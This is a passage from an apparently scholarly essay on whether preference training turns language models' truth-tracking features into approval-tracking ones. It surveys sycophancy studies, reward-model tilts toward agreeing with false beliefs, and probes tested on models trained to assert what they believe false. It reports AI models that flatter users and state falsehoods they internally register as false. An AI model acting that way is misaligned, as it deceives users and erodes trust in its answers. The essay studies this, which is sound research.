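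A second reason is that a model needs the facts to predict approval. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, make the general point with an investor who cares only about her returns but still needs accurate beliefs about how firms will perform so that she can choose what to buy. They apply this to pretraining, but it also applies to preference training. Suppose the rater shares the user's false belief on the 100 questions where the user states one. On the other 900, the rater knows the answer and the prompt gives no clue to the rater's opinion. If each question has two possible answers, a model that could only repeat users' claims would earn 100 rewards on the first group and about 450 on the second by guessing. A model that also had a truth feature could earn all 1,000.

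However, a feature that tracked popular belief would do almost as well, provided that most people were right about most of the 900 questions. The same is true of a feature that tracked expert opinion, if the raters were experts. How much a language model needs to track facts also depends on how much the prompt reveals about the rater's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann cite models from the philosophy of biology in which organisms do better by not learning about their environment before they act. If users always stated what the rater believed, a language model could likewise earn every reward by repeating it, and the reward would do nothing to keep its truth feature accurate.

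### Flattery without ignorance

The preservation view also relies on the difference between agreeing with a known falsehood and no longer registering that it is false. A courtier who knows the harvest has failed might agree with the king that it was good, then go home and buy grain before the price rises. Another courtier, who has agreed with the king for so long that he now believes it, would buy nothing. The two behave identically at court, so they can be distinguished only by what they do elsewhere.

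According to the preservation view, a model that flatters its users resembles the first courtier. It may agree with one user that Sydney is the capital of Australia and still tell another to go to Canberra to visit the parliament. Its truth feature may separate the true sentence from the false one even while the model is flattering someone. The comparison requires only that the feature stay accurate and that the readout sometimes go against it, not that the model have a courtier's motives.

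Some early probing results pointed to such a split. Levinstein and Herrmann describe work by Burns and colleagues (2022), whose probes classified statements as true or false slightly more accurately than the models did when asked directly. This suggested that the models sometimes represented a statement as true while their output implied it was false.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on role-play, using 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from the default assistant and half from 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. The hardest version of the test placed both the true and the false answer after the persona's prompt, so that the prompt alone could not distinguish them. Many of the eight earlier probes failed, but the paper's new linear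 probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, separated true from false answers better than any of them. A model can therefore carry a usable signal that a claim is false even in a context where it would normally assert it.

Those personas came from prompts, however, whereas preference training changes the weights. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on both prompted and trained falsehoods. When prompts induced 31 open-weight models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested 13 "model organisms", models trained to show a particular behaviour, in this case asserting the opposite of what they believe. Every detector that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy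 of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the models' beliefs.

Cooney's result means that a probe's success on prompted falsehoods is poor evidence that truth features survive training that rewards falsehoods. The probes may have relied on signs that a prompt had asked for a lie, and a model that lies because of its training would not show those signs. The result does not refute the claim that truth features survive, since the models' beliefs still showed in their reasoning.

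### Kept only as a means

Even if the feature stays accurate, its function may change. Suppose preference training leaves a truth feature in place only because accurate readings help the model win approval. On Goldstein and Levinstein's account of function, one could then conclude that the feature's function is now to win approval. Similarly, the courtier might pay informants for accurate reports from the provinces only so that he knows which flattery the king will soon see through. It is natural to describe the informants' job as finding out the facts, but also as keeping the courtier in favour.

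A defender of preservation can reply that every evolved function is a means to something else. Pumping blood helps animals survive, but it is still the heart's function because it is the heart's particular contribution. A truth feature's particular contribution is separating true statements from false ones, whatever later layers do with the result.

This reply works best if the model uses the truth feature even when it flatters the user. A simpler network might repeat the user's claim whenever there is one and use the truth feature only when there is none. In the example of 1,000 questions, using the feature would then be rewarded only on the 900 where the rater's belief is true. Evidence from the preference stage couldn't show whether training kept the feature because it tracks truth or because it tracks the rater's belief. The defender would have to rely on pretraining to argue that the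 feature still has a truth function.

The objection is also a problem for anyone who uses it to support the approval argument. Pretraining, too, kept the feature only because it helped predict text. If a feature's function is always the final goal it serves, this feature never had the function of tracking truth. Preference training would then have changed its function from predicting text to winning rater approval, without removing a truth function.

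### Nothing to lose

Levinstein and Herrmann reject the scepticism behind this view, but they quote two statements of it. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a language model only captures which words are likely to follow which others, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. "The model itself has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking", he wrote. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together sequences of words without reference to their meaning.

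These statements are about text prediction, not preference training. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, come closest in print to extending them to preference training. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains a sentence's meaning by its role in the inferences people make rather than by how it represents the world. They say that truth in language models is relative to the training data and propose a consensus theory of truth for these models that rests partly on human feedback. Under such a theory, preference training would change whose agreement determines what is true for the model.

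The step can be reconstructed with a little probability. A base model must predict text by many kinds of writer, and it usually has to infer from the text so far which kind it is dealing with. Let *s* stand for a kind of speaker, *x* for the text so far and *w* for what comes next. Then

$$P(w \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(w \mid s, x).$$

In the Sydney conversation, a base model might give 90 per cent of the weight to speakers who would correct the user and 10 per cent to speakers who would agree. Preference training could then raise agreement to 77 per cent by shifting weight to the second group. The equation shows that one can describe both stages of training without mentioning truth, though it does not show that networks compute their predictions this way, since it is true of any probabilities. In pretraining, an answer is acceptable if a likely writer would have given it, and in preference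 training, if a rater would approve of it. On this view, preference training changes a feature from tracking the first kind of acceptability to tracking the second.

### What the 2023 probes had found

Two studies from 2023 made this view more credible, though neither set out to defend it. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, companies and scientific facts. Using a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they tested each probe on a subject it had not seen in training. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the same probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than chance. When they added the original facts and some negated statements about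 companies to the training data, accuracy rose to only 53 to 60 per cent.

They concluded that the probes were probably detecting some other property that happened to accompany truth in the training data, such as "true and commonly believed" or "believed by person X". Better data would rule out some of these, but researchers can label only statements whose truth they can establish, so properties such as acceptance by scientists will always be hard to separate from truth. If some labels are wrong, a probe for common belief could even score higher than a probe for truth.

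The probes of Burns and colleagues were meant to avoid this problem by using no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It looks for a probe *p* that treats the two as opposites, by minimising

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

where *x*⁺ is the text with "Yes" and *x*⁻ the text with "No". The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when one of them is zero.

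Farquhar and colleagues proved that this does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters, a probe makes both terms zero if it outputs 1 for *x*⁺ and 0 for *x*⁻ when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes achieved a low loss but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate, usually because they had learnt to detect which sentence in each pair contained a negation.

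Farquhar and colleagues also showed that unsupervised probes can detect another speaker's opinion instead of the correct answer. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews, each followed by a statement that "Alice" thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The prompt described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agreed. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately, but not whether the review was positive. In another experiment, Alice answered questions about the topic of a text but always gave wrong answers about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes reproduced her errors on companies, even though they classified other topics well.

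This fits the idea that a language model's features track speakers. Farquhar and colleagues think it likely that models have features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, since these would help to predict text on the internet. But they also caution that the probes might have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer. The model also still represented the correct answers. In the film experiment its activity formed two large groups according to Alice's opinion, and each was divided according to the actual review, so the probes had found the most prominent feature but not the only one. These experiments therefore give little support to a strong version of the fourth view, in which there are only features for what speakers say. A weaker version is still possible, since whether a review is positive depends on text in the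 prompt and not on a fact about the wider world.

Later work has answered some of the doubts about probes. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions did not simply track how probable a text was. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a new probe and eight earlier ones on three further sets of cases in which truth conflicts with a property that often accompanies it. In one set, false answers were more likely than true ones. In another, the model played a character with a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, only the false answer followed the formatting instructions. The new probe was the only one to pass all three tests.

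That is good evidence that probes can find something better than likely text or the current persona's opinion. But a defender of the fourth view can still reply that the new probe tracks the opinions of the default assistant, which is one more speaker. Von Klinski and colleagues define the model's "default belief" as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They removed the questions on which the assistant was wrong, so its opinion matches the truth on every question that remained. The models had also already been post-trained, so the result cannot establish what their features tracked before post-training.

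### Deriving errors from a shared record

The main reply to the fourth view is that predicting many speakers may require a record of the facts. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose words are easier to predict with some internal model of physics. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to predicting coin tosses, where someone who sees only heads and tails does better by estimating the coin's bias. Williams's case of a writer who is bad at geography extends the reply to speakers who make mistakes, since a model predicts that writer's words by adjusting a correct answer.

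A shared record of the facts could save a model storage. Suppose a model has to predict what 1,000 kinds of speaker would say about the capitals of 200 countries, and each kind is wrong about ten of them. Storing each kind's answers separately takes 200,000 entries. Storing the correct capitals once, plus each kind's errors, takes 10,200 entries (200 capitals and 10,000 errors). A network with limited capacity would therefore benefit from keeping one record and deriving the errors from it. The accuracy of that record would help the network predict what speakers say, even when they are wrong.

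But the fewest entries are needed when the shared record holds the most common opinion, which may be false. If 600 of the 1,000 kinds of speaker thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, it would take fewer entries to store "Sydney" in the shared record and list the 400 who knew it was Canberra as exceptions. Saving space produces a record of the facts only where most speakers are right. Williams also points out that a model might keep no record of the facts and instead use the statistics of how country and city names occur together.

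Facts help a model predict much more text than just the answers to direct questions. Reports of parliamentary debates, the addresses of embassies and the biographies of ministers all place the Australian government in Canberra, and many people who would answer "Sydney" in a quiz have read or written such texts. A model that recorded Sydney as the capital would need exceptions for all of them. Facts with many such consequences are therefore the most likely to have a truth-tracking feature in a base model. The case is weaker for subjects where the texts share the same mistake. Books on astrology largely agree with one another, and a model would predict them better by representing what astrologers believe than by representing what the planets do.

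If the shared record exists, the fourth view is wrong about the features that use it, and those features have the truth function that the preservation view assumes. If base models instead rely on common opinion or word statistics, preference training has no truth function to preserve or replace, although it could still create one. The answer may differ between features of the same model.

The table sets out what each of the four views implies about the three parts of the re-functioning claim.

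| View | Does the reward select for approval rather than truth? | Does the selection act on the feature itself? | Does a new function replace the old one? | Who holds it in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | Yes | Yes, tracking raters' beliefs becomes the function | Reconstruction; the nearest source is Christiano and colleagues' human simulator |
| Truth | No, it selects for truth at least in part | Yes | The feature gains a truth function that it did not have before | Coelho Mollo and Millière; Williams, mainly about the task of the whole model |
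| Preservation | It may | No, apart from leaving the feature in place; the readout changes | No, the truth function remains | Reconstruction; Farquhar and colleagues describe outputs that contradict encoded knowledge |
| Nothing to lose | Yes | Possibly | One kind of acceptability may replace another, but no truth function is lost | Shanahan and Bender and colleagues on text prediction; Arai and Tsugawa come nearest on preference training |

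## What raters reward when truth and agreement come apart

The first part of the re-functioning claim is that preference training rewards approval rather than truth. On most questions, researchers can't tell which of the two is being rewarded, because the answer that raters approve is also the true one. They have therefore studied prompts in which a user states a false belief. Agreeing with the user in these cases is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is false or unsound.

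Much of the later work builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which first tested five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. Assistants that could identify John Donne as the author of a poem would discuss it as Sylvia Plath's if the user said she wrote it. Developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, so Sharma and colleagues then examined the feedback itself.

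### Which properties predict a rater's choice

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of comparisons in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in each pair on 23 properties, such as truthfulness, politeness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. For each property *i*, the variable φ*ᵢ* is 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if there is no difference. The model they fitted was

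$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i\Big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of named properties in place of the difference between two scores. The weight α*ᵢ* measures how much property *i* affects the choice when the answers are otherwise equal.

The fitted model, which uses 23 properties, predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not seen. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72 per cent. No single property changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

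The positive weight on truthfulness is compatible with the screening-off premise that truth makes no difference to the reward once the rater's belief is fixed. The analysis doesn't measure what raters believed, and a rater who prefers true answers only because she recognises them as true would produce the same weight. GPT-4 also supplied the truthfulness labels, so a false answer that GPT-4 labelled true and the rater believed would count as evidence that raters reward truth.

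The weight on matching the user's beliefs raises a different problem for the approval argument, because the rater may not share those beliefs. If she approves an answer because it is tactful or supportive, the reward depends on something other than what she believes, and the argument's first premise is false as stated. Approval has at least two possible sources, the rater's own beliefs and her liking for answers that side with the user, and a feature that tracked one would differ from a feature that tracked the other. The user's view is often in the prompt, whereas the model has to infer the rater's.

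### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

To measure how often a false answer is preferred to a correction, Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Vaccines are dangerous" is in the easiest group, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" is in the hardest. Each prompt had three kinds of answer: a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user.

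The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred answers that agreed with a user's misconception over corrections without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred corrections with an explanation over answers that agreed, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the answers that agreed 45 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent figure is a poor measure of any preference for falsehood. People wrote the bare corrections and deliberately left out details, while each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples. A reward model that scored only detail and fluency could have produced a similar result. The 45 per cent figure is more informative because both answers gave reasons, though the agreeing answers still had the advantage of being selected from thousands.

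Sharma and colleagues also showed the agreeing answers and the explained corrections to crowdworkers, with five people judging each pair. The crowdworkers could not look anything up. They tended to prefer the corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false. This is better evidence for the approval argument than the earlier regression, because these raters were not the users who held the misconception and had no opinion of their own in the prompt to defend.

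Sharma and colleagues call their dataset of misconceptions a proof of concept and accept that some of the statements might be true. The hardest group includes the claim that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss. A reward model that sides with the user on this claim has not clearly chosen a falsehood.

In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model selects truthful answers when they are available. They told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each prompt and compared ways of selecting the best one. An ideal selector that always preferred truthful answers still selected a sycophantic one on about 25 per cent of the hardest misconceptions, presumably because no sample corrected the user. Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic answer on about 75 per cent. So on roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful answer was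 available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

When they added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them, the same reward model selected truthful answers more often. It must therefore have been able to distinguish some of the truthful answers from the false ones, even though it did not favour the truthful ones without the request. Similarly, on the preservation view, language models detect a falsehood but still give it a high score or endorse it confidently.

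### From a tilted reward to a changed model

A reward that favours agreement on some prompts affects the language model only through training, and how much it does so depends on the model's existing habits. Shapira and colleagues prove an exact result about this for the ideal solution to the training objective. Let *g* be any measure of behaviour, such as 1 for an answer that agrees with a false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. In their notation a larger β means stronger optimisation. Then

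$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

The left-hand side is the change in how common the behaviour is. The numerator on the right is the covariance between the behaviour and the exponentiated reward over the reference model's answers. Agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the user have higher exponentiated rewards on average than answers that correct him, and less common if they have lower ones.

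The formula simplifies when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief with probability *p*, and agreeing earns a reward of 1.0 while correcting earns 0.5. With β at 1, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\big(e^{1.0}-e^{0.5}\big)}{p\,e^{1.0}+(1-p)\,e^{0.5}}.$$

If *p* is 0.30, the numerator is 0.21 × 1.07, or about 0.225, and the denominator is about 1.97, so the probability of agreeing rises by about 0.11, to 0.41. If *p* is 0.01, the numerator is about 0.011 and the denominator about 1.66, so the probability rises by about 0.006, to 0.016. The reward tilt is 0.5 in both cases. The difference comes from the factor *p*(1−*p*), which is largest when the model gives the two answers equally often and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same one.

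Moderate preference training therefore mainly affects questions that the model already answers inconsistently, and has little effect on facts that it states correctly almost every time. Stronger training can change those answers too. In the two-answer case, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by *e* raised to β times the tilt. With β at 10 and a tilt of 0.5, the odds grow about 148-fold, so a model that agreed 1 per cent of the time before training would agree about 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

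The result also helps explain why two ways of optimising against Claude 2's reward model had different effects in Sharma and colleagues' study. In best-of-*N* sampling, a model produces *N* answers and the reward model picks one, which mimics the effect of training without changing any weights. As *N* rose from 1 to 32, the model repeated users' wrong attributions of poems less often, and users' opinions had less effect on its answers to questions. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat wrong attributions and to praise work that the user liked. In a different model with 52 billion parameters, praise and opinion-matching increased, while the repetition of wrong attributions showed no clear trend.

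One reward model can produce opposite trends because the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers, and the two experiments with Claude 2's reward model used different starting models. Optimisation will favour corrections if the starting model writes good corrections and clumsy agreeing answers, and will favour agreement if the reverse is true. The formula does not fully explain the results, because it treats each prompt separately, while reinforcement learning on one set of prompts also changes behaviour on others. But it does show that a reward model's occasional preference for falsehoods is not enough to conclude that training on it makes models more sycophantic.

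Strong optimisation also gives extra weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, scores 5. Corrections then average 0.5. Under weak optimisation (β = 0.1), the average exponentiated reward is 1.11 for agreement and 1.06 for correction, so agreement increases. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), the averages are 2.7 and 15.7, so corrections increase instead. Strong optimisation can also increase false answers if a model occasionally produces a brilliant defence of something false. Sharma and colleagues' selected answers show what such a defence looks like, though ordinary training samples far fewer answers to each prompt than the 4,096 they selected from.

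### How often the reward is tilted

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreeing with the user over correcting the user. From Sharma and colleagues' test set, they took question-answering prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with three public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and was similar across the reward models, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

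They then sorted the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-*N* sampling to answers from a separate model. Selecting from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts with a positive tilt and reduced it on the rest. Other developers had trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning, and the resulting model was more sycophantic than the starting model on the full set of prompts.

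Shapira and colleagues obtained the candidate answers behind these figures by instructing the generating model either to support the user's stance without admitting that the stance could be wrong, or to put factual accuracy first. An instruction to support someone also changes the tone of an answer, and they did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured tilt may be a preference for encouraging prose. In the test with best-of-*N* sampling, the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the two steps were not independent. The test still shows that a tilt measured on instructed answers carries over to uninstructed answers from another model.

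If the estimate is roughly right, correcting the user earned a higher reward than agreeing on 60 to 70 per cent of prompts where the user was wrong. Suppose agreeing earns 0.5 more than correcting on 35 per cent of these prompts and 0.5 less on the other 65 per cent. A model that always agreed would then earn 0.15 less per prompt, on average, than one that always corrected the user. A model would gain from agreeing only if it could recognise the prompts where agreement earns more and agree just on those, so the reward in these experiments does not select for agreement as such.

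Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons even when agreement has the lower average reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average difference in reward depends on the log-odds of each comparison, so a few answers that almost always lose can outweigh many that win slightly more often than not. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth, which is obviously absurd, wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so agreement has a slightly lower average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases can arise with any majority for agreement short of unanimity.

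### Agreement with users who are right

Raters can reasonably prefer agreement when the user is correct, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sorted preference data by whether the user's claim deserved agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They used HH-RLHF, the Anthropic comparisons that Sharma and colleagues had analysed; votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models; and Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. A language model judged the validity of each claim and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

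Their main measure is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
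| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They argue that this undermines the simple explanation that models learn flattery because annotators like it.

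The rows for false factual claims are the most relevant to a dispute about truth features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give one such figure for the American annotators in Community Alignment, who preferred the more agreeable answer in 29.3 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.2 per cent. This margin of +10.1 points is larger than the same annotators' margin of +3.4 points for agreement with true factual claims. It comes from only 375 comparisons, or about 125 choices, since each choice among four answers yields three comparisons. That is too few to be strong evidence, but the result goes against the paper's general conclusion in the kind of case that the Sydney example represents.

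The grading is also somewhat uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models repeat the grading for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and agreement on which answer was more validating was only fair to moderate. But all three graders found a positive overall margin in every dataset.

How strongly raters prefer agreement with valid claims also bears on whether preference training turns truth features into features that track approval. When a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the true answer is also the agreeable one, and a rater who picks it may be rewarding either property. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data could reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. What the model learns from these examples then depends on its other training examples, where agreement and truth differ.

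### Whose belief the rater endorses

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations of why raters might favour agreement with a false belief. A rater may like answers that spare the user's feelings, whatever she thinks of the claim. Or she may hold the same false belief and prefer the answer she thinks is true. If the second explanation matters much, the preference for agreement should be strongest when raters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

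The Meta figures offer some support. Chatbot Arena's voters compare answers to their own questions, and the margin for invalid moral and interpersonal claims was far higher there than in the other two datasets. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions to annotators. Across all claims, HH-RLHF had the highest margin, and its crowdworkers judged the answers as if they had written the requests.

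If raters mostly reward answers they believe, the approval argument is right about what the reward selects for, and a feature that tracked raters' beliefs would help the model get more reward. If raters mostly reward tact, tracking the user's stated view would be more useful, and the model may already have a separate feature for that. There would then be less need for a truth feature to change what it tracks, because tactful answers require separate features for what the user thinks and whether the user is right.

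### Errors that more raters would remove

Some of the raters' errors are noise, which a reward model averages out, and some are bias, which it learns. Polling several raters helps to tell them apart, because adding votes makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer each rater tends to prefer. If each rater independently prefers the false answer with probability 0.3, a majority of five will prefer it only 16 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.6, the majority will prefer it 68 per cent of the time.

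Sharma and colleagues suggest aggregating more people's preferences as one way to improve reward models. This would help with misconceptions where most raters already favour the correction, which appear to be the majority, but not with those where most people find the falsehood more convincing. To judge the latter, raters would need expertise or access to references, and the crowdworkers in the experiment had neither.

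The 45 per cent figure for Claude 2's reward model is the share of the hardest misconceptions on which this fixed network scored the false answer higher, not a rate of human error. Raters may have preferred the false answers in the comparisons used to train it, or they may have preferred the truth and the network failed to learn this. Anthropic also combined human judgements of helpfulness with a language model's judgements of harmlessness, which makes the cause harder to trace.

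The gain in truthfulness that Ouyang and colleagues reported was on tasks where the prompt contained the answer. On these tasks, a rater can catch an invented detail by comparing the response with the prompt. She can't do that when the question is what colour the Sun is in space and the prompt doesn't contain the answer. A model could therefore become more truthful on the first kind of task and less truthful on the second.

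### Agreement that comes before the reward

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic, agreeing with false beliefs, at the start of reinforcement learning. They inferred that pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers probably contribute to this, but their measurements do not separate the two. A base model could well learn sycophancy from its training text, in which people often agree with one another, but the example answers that developers write or select could also teach it.

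This weakens the case against human feedback as the sole cause of sycophancy, but the covariance result makes the two explanations compatible. In the worked case, something earlier produced the 30 per cent of agreeing answers, and the reward then added 11 points. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that if Claude 2's reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, but sycophancy remained.

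Agreement can also rise without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models fixed messages from imaginary users, most of them containing claims that a good answer would challenge or qualify. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference. The weights stayed the same, so the profile changed only how the models used their existing features in that response.

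Without any profile, these 14 models agreed inappropriately at rates ranging from 0.18 per cent to almost 48 per cent. All of them are commercial or openly released assistants, and developers routinely use some form of preference training for such models. The lowest rates show that this training need not leave a model sycophantic, but not whether a better reward, a stronger starting model or a later correction was responsible.

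### When developers change the signal

Changing the reward while keeping everything else fixed tests its influence more directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with a language model as the judge. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, from a catalogue of values that AI systems express in conversation. They then had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. Under its rubric for social harmony, the best answers "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had a rubric that rewarded its opposite.

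They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps on each rubric. For all 20 values, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained to show its opposite. The rates averaged 39.9 and 36.9 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent for a neutral rubric. The gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000. When they chose values at random, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often for some values and less often for others.

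The causal claim is unusually secure because the only planned difference between the paired runs was the rubric. The effect is small, though, even with values chosen to make it as large as possible. The experiment also shows that a reward can favour agreement over truth without relying on any human rater's beliefs. The judge applied a written standard, and rewarding the kindness it described also rewarded agreement.

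OpenAI saw a similar change in a deployed model, GPT-4o, and rolled back an update in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed such behaviour to too much weight on short-term preference signals in post-training. This is the developer's own diagnosis of a single event, without a controlled comparison like the one in the Meta experiment. But it fits the covariance result, in which putting more weight on a signal that favours agreement makes the model agree more wherever it already agrees some of the time.

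### Rewards that bypass approval

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the two-answer case, the correction is a penalty on agreement equal to the tilt, or 0.5. With this penalty, the model still agrees 30 per cent of the time, as it did before training. To apply the penalty, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement and must know which users are wrong.

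*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) bases its reward on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method devised for surveys whose organisers can't check the answers. The reward uses neither raters nor correct answers. A model receives a true-or-false question along with the user's opinion, and produces a group of answers, each with a prediction of how the whole group will respond. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group's predictions implied.

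Suppose a user insists that the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true. If 60 per cent of the model's answers say "false" but every prediction of that share was 50 per cent, each "false" scores ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and each "true" scores ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. A second term in the score rewards accurate predictions. On the true-or-false benchmark, training with this reward reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from 23 to 4 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent.

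This reward does not directly select for truth, because no fact about Australia enters into the calculation. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their method is meant to draw out the model's own belief, not the correct answer. A model that held a popular misconception could therefore earn a high score for repeating it. Accuracy improved because the model was usually right when no one was pressing it to change its answer.

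In the same experiments, this reward improved behaviour about as much as one based on the correct answers, even though only the second reward depends on the facts. A fall in sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that training selected for truth, and a rise doesn't prove that it selected for raters' beliefs.

### Where approval wins over truth

The first part of the re-functioning claim holds in a limited range of cases. The clearest are questions where raters cannot check the answer and find a falsehood at least as convincing as its correction. The reward model for Claude 2 preferred a false answer on almost half of the hardest misconceptions, even when the correction came with an explanation. Rubrics that count contradiction as unkind have a similar effect. In both cases, a model can increase its reward by giving false answers, provided it already gives them sometimes.

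The claim is false when the reward comes from answer keys or program tests, unless the key is wrong. It is also too strong for learned rewards in general. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward favoured correcting the user, and in the Meta data, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. These results are evidence against the idea that the reward selects for agreement with the user. They don't show whether it selects for truth or for what raters believe, because a well-informed rater would approve a correction in either case.

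The reward thus favors different things depending on the prompt, the raters and the instructions, and the model uses the same truth feature across all of these prompts. That feature may increase reward on a question about capitals by making the answer accurate, and on a question about diet by helping the model anticipate a common mistake. Anyone who argues that preference training gives the feature one new function has to specify which of these contributions counts. The case that the feature comes to track approval is strongest if the hard questions count most, because only on those does the answer raters believe differ from the correct one. But hard questions are a small part of what raters see, and on the rest the feature can increase reward just by tracking the truth.

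## Whether training for approval makes models more convincing but not more correct

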